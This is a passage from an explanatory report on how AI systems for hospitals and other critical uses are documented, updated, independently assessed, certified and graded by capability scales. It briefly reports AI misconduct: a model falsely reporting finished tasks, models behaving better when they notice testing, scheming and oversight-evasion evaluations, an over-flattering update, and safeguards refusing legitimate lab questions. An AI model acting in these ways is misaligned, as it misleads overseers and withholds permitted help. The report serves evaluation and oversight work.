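| Version | 3.2, with the alert threshold at 0.40 | Latest release |
| Supervision | A radiologist reads every film within four hours | Keep a human in the loop |
| Incidents | The hospital's safety officer tells the supplier within 24 hours; the supplier tells the regulator and other customers | Contact support |

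Suppose the hospital wants to use the tool in intensive care, where staff take X-rays at the bedside with portable machines. The specific document gives the hospital grounds to refuse, because the tool missed a quarter of the collapsed lungs on such films. The test included only 80 such cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 16 to 36 per cent, but even 16 per cent may be too high. The vague document's figure of 90 per cent is correct (252 of 280) but gives the hospital no reason to refuse.

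The last row matters most when several companies are involved. A nurse may notice the missed collapse, the tool's maker may be responsible for investigating it, and only the supplier of the underlying model may be able to fix the fault. If the document doesn't name who must report the failure, each may assume that another has done so, leaving other hospitals without a warning.

A specific document can still be wrong, since it contains the supplier's own claims, but it is easy to check. The hospital can run the tool on 100 of its own films and compare the results with those in the table. It could not check a claim like "extensively validated" this way.

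### System cards for general-purpose models

System cards mostly cover a different subject, which is whether the model could do serious harm anywhere. OpenAI had outside teams test GPT-5 for long autonomous work, scheming, deception, evasion of oversight, planning laboratory work, and hacking. For the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the results with those of recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of Sol, according to its *Scheming research*.

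Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of its models more generally. Two sections of the August 2026 report cover misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings and risks from automated research. The evaluator METR has published a review of each section, so readers can compare the company's account with an outsider's.

Some of this is useful to a hospital. If a model often reports finishing a task it could not do, as GPT-5.5 did in Apollo's test, the hospital should not rely on the model's reports alone to confirm that it sent a referral. But a system card cannot give the failure rate for discharge summaries at a particular hospital, because the developer does not know which records, instructions and tools the hospital will use. The company that builds the hospital's product on top of the model has to measure that rate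 and write the document in the table above.

Test conditions also limit what readers can conclude from the cards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, among the reasons that testing the finished model is not enough. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use.

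### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much of this documentation for high-risk systems, which include safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

| Subject | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Describe the system's purpose, version, design, data, tests and limitations before sale, include dated and signed test reports, and keep the file current |
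| Logs | Build the system to record relevant events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Instructions for deployers | State the purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human supervision needed, maintenance and any changes planned in advance |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an "appropriate" level of each, keep to it throughout the system's life, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
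| Serious incidents | Tell the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone may have died because of the system, or two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. A provider that declared its tool finds 75 per cent of collapsed lungs on portable machines would still have to argue that this is good enough for the purpose. The full technical file is written for the authorities, and deployers are entitled only to the instructions, so a hospital that wants the signed test reports should ask for them in its contract.

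Under the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own compliance for most stand-alone high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure. AI inside a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, is assessed through that product's process. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or defence purposes, so armed forces have to set their own requirements.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU product-safety law. Until then, deployers can get the information mainly by making it a condition of purchase.

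Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into specific requirements, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish theirs by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when the one on quality management did. Without a listed standard, a provider has to show in some other way that its system's accuracy is appropriate, which leaves more room for dispute.

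### Change control

Documentation for version 3.2 of an AI system is little help to a hospital running version 3.3. Change control is the process an organisation uses to decide on a change, test it, record it and keep a way to reverse it.

The hospital also creates a different system when it rewrites the instructions to a language model, connects a new database or moves the alert threshold, even though the supplier's version number stays the same. The record of a version should therefore include the model, the instructions, the tools, the data sources and the settings.

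### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires medical device manufacturers to get new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a device such as a hip implant better than an AI model that the manufacturer wants to retrain twice a year.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes in advance. The manufacturer includes the plan in its first application and can then make the approved changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the main difference between the draft and the December version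 was that the FDA widened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. For the X-ray tool, with invented numbers, the process might go like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the change. It wants to retrain the tool to read films from a third make of fixed machine, C. The purpose stays the same, and every hospital will get the same update.
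2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model and test it. The test uses 200 new films of collapsed lungs from machine C, and the tool may miss at most 12. That result would support a miss rate of no more than 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The tool must also pass fresh tests on machines A and B.
3. It assesses the impact. The retrained model might get better on machine C and worse on machine A, so the manufacturer explains how the tests would detect this and how it would restore the old version.
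4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and may ask for a narrower change or a stricter test.
5. A year later the manufacturer retrains the tool. If it misses 9 of the 200 and passes the other tests, the manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions and releases the new version. If it misses 15, the new version stays in the laboratory.

A change outside the plan, such as reading children's X-rays, goes back to the ordinary rules and would probably need a new application.

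How much protection the plan gives depends on the details of the test. If the test allows the detection rate for collapsed lungs to fall by up to one percentage point with each version, a tool that began at 95 per cent could fall to 90 per cent after five updates, all of which passed. Comparing every new version with the original prevents this.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that a substandard model passes by luck. If a model just below the required standard has a one in 20 chance of passing each test, a manufacturer that retrains five times and uses a fresh test each time has a 23 per cent chance of at least one lucky pass (1 − 0.95⁵). The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test harder after each failure.

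Similarly, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, if the provider planned and documented those changes at the first assessment.

### When the supplier changes the model

Predetermined plans assume that the manufacturer controls the model. Many products now use a general-purpose model hosted by another company, which can change it or switch it off.

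Updates can change a model's behaviour substantially. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023.

The first version of their study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so the model's default answer had changed more than its ability. This is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but a deployer's software would have stopped working either way.

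Some suppliers offer dated model versions that they promise not to alter. A deployer of a critical application should use one, although the supplier may still change the filters and other software around the model. The deployer can rerun a fixed set of cases every night to detect sudden changes.

Suppliers also retire dated versions. Suppose a hospital claims that its summarising tool makes a serious mistake at most once in 1,000 records, and the supplier announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. To support the same claim for the replacement, the hospital needs to check 3,000 fresh records and find no serious mistakes. At three minutes per record, this takes 150 hours, or 15 weeks for two doctors who can each spare five hours a week. The old model would be retired before they finished. One serious mistake would raise the total to about 4,700 records and add 85 hours.

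The hospital can avoid this by insisting on a notice period longer than its testing takes, keeping a second model already tested, or preparing to do the work by hand for a few months. It could also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. Nobody could then withdraw the model, but the hospital would have to maintain it and deal with its security faults.

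A medical device maker has less freedom, because it cannot honestly describe a planned change to a model if another company will decide what the change is. It could still ask the FDA to approve a fixed test that any replacement model must pass, but the FDA might reasonably object that a new model can fail in ways the test does not cover.

### The market for independent assessment

How far an independent assessor can be trusted depends on who pays for the work, what the assessor can see and who controls the report.

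Britain has tried to build an industry of such assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance in Britain and put their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024. It suggested that the contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. Independent firms were only a small part of that market, and the figures do not measure the quality of its work.

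The roadmap identified problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers cannot easily tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Few people know both machine learning and a field such as railway signalling. Developers are reluctant to show outsiders confidential material, and assessors need new methods to keep up with the technology. These problems reinforce each other. If buyers cannot recognise good work, a firm that spends three months testing a system will lose business to one that fills in a checklist in a week.

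The government's first proposals included an £11 million innovation fund and work towards certifying or registering the people who carry out assurance. Registering people is easier than certifying AI systems because it does not require an agreed test for the systems. But even a well-qualified assessor cannot check test data without access to it. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026.

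### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest AI developers have begun to give outsiders more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

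A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The terms differ considerably. The table draws on METR's first report under the new access, Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

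| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Eleven weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
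| Other limits | No veto | OpenAI has to confirm what its staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Working without payment removes the incentive to please a paying client, but an assessor may still hesitate to annoy a company that decides whether to invite it back. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

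In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

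OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx's objection is strong because staff can point out problems that an outsider would not think to look for. A list of approved contacts makes it less likely that assessors will hear about such problems, even if the company never refuses a request.

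**Redaction and veto.** METR's new access to Anthropic led to more redactions than an earlier, much shallower review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That earlier review was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto under the later arrangement. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, say that evidence had been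 redacted and describe what kind.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence, because a company has little to remove from the report of an assessor who saw little. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

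Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because outside Anthropic only a few METR employees could examine the full evidence. Transluce's arrangement partly addresses this by giving the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits on its work as essential.

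These assessments examine whether the developer's models might work against its intentions or speed up AI research dangerously. None of them covers whether a hospital or power company should use a model. A power company that wants its own assessor has to offer similar access to its records, including past faults and the complete test results, and to the engineers who will supervise the system.

### Certification

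A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that something meets a published standard. One argument for certifying AI is that some deployers cannot assess it themselves. A small clinic has no machine-learning specialists and cannot collect 200 films of collapsed lungs. If 200 clinics each spent 150 hours testing the same tool, they would spend 30,000 hours in total. One certifier could test it better in 1,000 hours. Certification would also let suppliers answer one set of questions instead of 200, and let careful suppliers prove that they were better than their rivals.

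Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the science does not yet support the verification and auditing that people discuss. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that developers do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. On this view, a certificate would give a false impression of precision, and developers might aim for the certificate instead of looking for problems it does not cover.

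Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. If two competent certifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, the result would depend on which one the developer hired.

Certification can also fail when the certifier checks the wrong thing. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had repeatedly approved PIP's quality system, but that work did not include testing the implants. A certificate for an AI developer's management procedures could likewise be valid even if the developer's model missed a quarter of the collapsed lungs in images from portable machines.

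Cotra's objection is convincing for a certificate that a general-purpose model is safe, because no agreed test could support it, but it is much weaker against narrow claims. The weld inspection tool has a stated task, a known target of 90 per cent and films whose answers experts can check, and the FDA already authorises devices on evidence of this kind. A certifier could confirm with 95 per cent confidence that version 3.2 of the X-ray tool finds at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs on adult films from fixed machines of makes A and B. That certificate would not cover portable machines, and it would lapse with version 3.3 unless the change had passed a test agreed in advance.

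## Scales that grade what an AI system can do

A capability scale is an ordered set of levels for grading what an AI system can do. A small clinic that cannot test an AI system itself might hope to choose one by its published level. The level can guide such a deployer only if it predicts how the system will perform on tasks nobody has tried it on.

Rock climbing has a scale that grades ability fairly well. Climbers grade each route by difficulty, and describe themselves by the hardest grade they usually manage. Someone who regularly climbs 6a routes can expect to get up most 6a routes on an unfamiliar cliff. But a climber who is good on smooth slabs may fall off a 6a overhang, and the grade doesn't show how often that climber slips on easy routes.

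Four AI scales use very different methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, bases its scale on expert judgement. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI rank AI against skilled people. ADeLe, a method from university researchers and Microsoft, rates what each question requires of a model. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

| Scale | How it assigns a level | Where it places AI |
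|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Capability Indicators (2025) | Experts compare the best systems with descriptions of five levels in nine areas | Level 2 or 3 in each area in late 2024 |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Percentile among skilled adults | ChatGPT at level 1 of 5 in 2023 |
| ADeLe (2025) | The demand, on each of 18 scales, that a model meets half the time | A separate profile for each of 15 models |
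| METR's time horizons | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | About a working week in November 2026 |

### Comparing AI with people

The OECD published its AI capability indicators as a beta version in June 2025, to help governments plan for changes in education and work. Level 5 in each area matches human ability. The experts put AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined area of knowledge, learning and memory. They put it at level 2 for problem solving, social interaction, manipulation, robotic intelligence, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

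A hospital can't use "level 3 for vision" to choose an X-ray tool, because the rating describes the state of the art as a whole, not any particular product. A rating for one product wouldn't be enough either. The invented tool in the last section would have the same level for films from fixed and portable machines, even though it found 96 per cent of collapsed lungs on the former and 75 per cent on the latter.

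Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) in November 2023. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues graded narrow and general systems separately. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a Superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an Emerging general system.

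A general system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of mental tasks to be rated at that level, but the paper does not list the tasks, so two assessors could give the same model different levels. A percentile also doesn't measure how often a system fails. If the best tenth of radiologists miss 6 per cent of a certain kind of tumour, a system that matches them is rated "Expert" even though it also misses 6 per cent.

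Later proposals break general ability into parts. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A deployer who saw only the total would miss that the model could not remember last week's patients. In March 2026 Google DeepMind also proposed profiling systems on ten cognitive abilities and comparing their performance on each with that of a sample of adults.

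### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a scale with more familiar units. It grades a task by how long a person needs to do it, and an AI agent by the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The set it used in early 2026 had 228.
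2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours (√(1 × 4)). If there is no usable time for a task, an expert estimates it.
3. The agent attempts each task several times. Staff check the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, so that the probability of success on a task of length t is p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]. The number h sets where the curve crosses 50 per cent, and β sets how steeply it falls.
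5. The 50 per cent time horizon is h. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to each task, so someone who knows the project may need much less than two hours for the same work.

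A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its consistent failures were like those of Agent A, which always got the same prescriptions wrong.

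### METR's results in November 2026

By spring 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next results, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks.

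*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year, which puts the OECD's ratings from late 2024 well out of date.

The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and it may not extend to decisions such as which of two failing pumps to repair first.

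### The 80 per cent horizon and the missing 99

A critical application needs far more than even odds. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, but this depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Suppose two models both have a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours:

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 71 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1.0 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 7 minutes |

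METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resemble the first row, with a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of a little over one hour.

In March 2026 METR examined how much such figures depended on its choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The differences arise because METR's curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few surprising failures on those tasks make the fitted curve shallower everywhere.

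In one experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. By the arithmetic for failure rates, 95 per cent confidence in a success rate of at least 99 per cent takes 299 successes in a row, all on different tasks of similar length. METR's whole set had only 228 tasks, ranging from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Broken tasks would also matter more. If a faulty marking program rejected every answer to one task in 50, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent.

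METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50 and 80 per cent. That may be right, but a deployer also needs to know how long the horizons at those higher rates are now, and the table above shows that the 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to this.

### How solid are the horizons?

The choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on a few of those tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

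The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, though ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

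A deeper doubt is whether a task that takes a person longer is harder for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f:

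log[p/(1 − p)] = α − βθ

where α is the model's ability and θ is the task's difficulty. On average θ equals f(log₂ t), but each task and each family of similar tasks can be easier or harder than its length suggests.

They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold. They tested their version by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on others. It did better than the simpler curve on all 12 measures of accuracy.

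Most of the improvement came from older models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For current models, the finding is mainly a warning that there may be other flat stretches among tasks that take a week, and METR's usual curve would not show them.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of its difficulty among METR's software tasks. But they cite two cases outside software where the relationship was weak: METR's own attempt with questions about videos, and a study of a broad range of economically useful tasks. If task length does not predict success in hospital work, a hospital cannot use a time horizon to predict which of its tasks a system will complete.

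### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of real work tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the success rate was 79 per cent for checking on training runs but only 25 per cent for complex code that runs trained models.

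These results look much worse than METR's. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives it about an 83 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task. But the two organisations measured different things:

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written as tests, with clear instructions | Work that researchers gave to agents |
| Human time | Timed, for most tasks | Estimated |
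| Success | Mostly a computer's check of the result | Completion without a person's help |
| Selection | The same tasks for every model | Whatever researchers chose to delegate that month |

The factor in the last row could bias OpenAI's figure either way. Researchers may keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make the agents look better, or they may give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Real work also includes tasks that turn out to be impossible.

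Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of 80 per cent horizons. For the best models on 1 September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios drop to 33 and 41.

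METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, so the extrapolation may account for part of the difference. But no plausible choice of curve changes METR's 80 per cent figures by a factor of 33, and the nature of the work probably explains much of the rest. A deployer has no general way to convert one figure into the other. OpenAI could only find out how its agents did on its own tasks by recording the results.

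### From a level to a use

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to write discharge summaries, which take a doctor 20 minutes. The agent's 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, 120 times as long, but that does not necessarily mean the summaries will be easy for it.

METR's formula gives a failure rate of 5.4 per cent with a slope of 0.6 and 0.8 per cent with a slope of 1. The hospital wants at most one serious mistake in 1,000 summaries, so even the lower rate is eight times its limit. Both rates also depend on the assumptions that medical writing resembles software tasks and that every failure is serious, and the hospital has no evidence for either.

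METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job with an eight-hour day, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't grade. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Many readers have drawn broader conclusions from METR's graph anyway. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes widely shared posts implying that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

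Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's work is not hospital work, but the comparison shows that a model can lead a general ranking and still fall short of a particular employer's standard.

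A combined score can also rank models in the wrong order for a given job. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

This unevenness arises because developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Problems with checkable answers are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to test the work that models do best.

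A level may describe a system's best performance rather than its usual one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing less than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail many that take hours, so the title does not imply that the system is dependable.

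The scales can still help a deployer decide whether to run a trial. A model that fails nearly all ten-minute tasks of a certain kind is unlikely to manage the two-day ones, so a low level can make a trial unnecessary. A high level is a reason to run the trial, but it does not give the failure rate, and the Princeton study found that more capable models are not always more reliable.

### ADeLe and the prediction of individual cases

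The best reply to these objections is that a scale need not reduce a model to one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), introduced ADeLe to predict from a task's requirements whether a model will succeed at it.

The 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, knowledge of different subjects, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each scale starts at 0, with 5 or more for the greatest demands. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on all 18. A question about the safe dose of a drug for a child with kidney disease might rate 4 for medical knowledge, 2 for arithmetic and 0 for spatial reasoning.

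The researchers then test a model on thousands of rated questions. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, so ability and demand share the same units. The researchers also train a separate program on the results to estimate the model's chance of success on a new question from its combination of demand ratings alone.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Microsoft reported that the predictions were about 88 per cent accurate for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They were also more accurate than predictions from two less transparent methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the program had not been trained on. These results are direct evidence that the scale can help a deployer predict how a system will perform on individual cases, and the other three scales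 have no comparable evidence.

The ratings also revealed weaknesses in the benchmarks. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required specialised knowledge. A model could fail it for lack of facts, and a deployer who relied on the score alone would attribute the failure to poor reasoning.

The value of ADeLe's 88 per cent accuracy depends on how often the model it is predicting succeeds. If the model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, predicting success every time would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. ADeLe's predictions would be wrong 12 per cent of the time, a reduction of two-fifths.

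A hospital could still use such predictions to divide its work. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, 600 of them routine, and the program predicts that a model will succeed on at least 99 per cent of the routine ones. The hospital could give those 600 to the model and the other 400 to its staff. It would have to check the 99 per cent figure on its own cases, because the published tests used benchmark questions with known answers, not long tasks in which an agent takes many steps. The ratings might also leave out whatever makes a local question hard, such as an abbreviation that only one ward uses.

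### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies use another kind of capability level in their safety policies, called a dangerous-capability threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer commits to extra safeguards because the model might help someone cause a disaster, or cause one itself. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

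When it is unclear whether an AI system has a capability, developers should assume that it does if the capability is dangerous, but deployers should assume that it doesn't if they need to rely on it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. This was sensible because underestimating the agent could have had severe consequences. A hospital that is unsure whether an agent can write discharge summaries should assume that it can't.

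To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers give it good tools and many attempts, and a single success may be enough to worry them. But an operator who wants the model to defend the network every night needs to know how often it fails with the tools and time it will actually have.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" describes the pace of AI progress, not a model's performance at a task such as reading a weld film. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. Overall AI capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see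 the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

A model that a terrorist could not use to cause harm can still misread a pressure gauge, so a power company should not treat "below the High threshold" as a safety approval. When a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards this triggers may block legitimate work. A hospital laboratory that asks about a dangerous bacterium may get a refusal, so it should include such questions in its own tests.

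## Classes based on authority, consequence and type of technology

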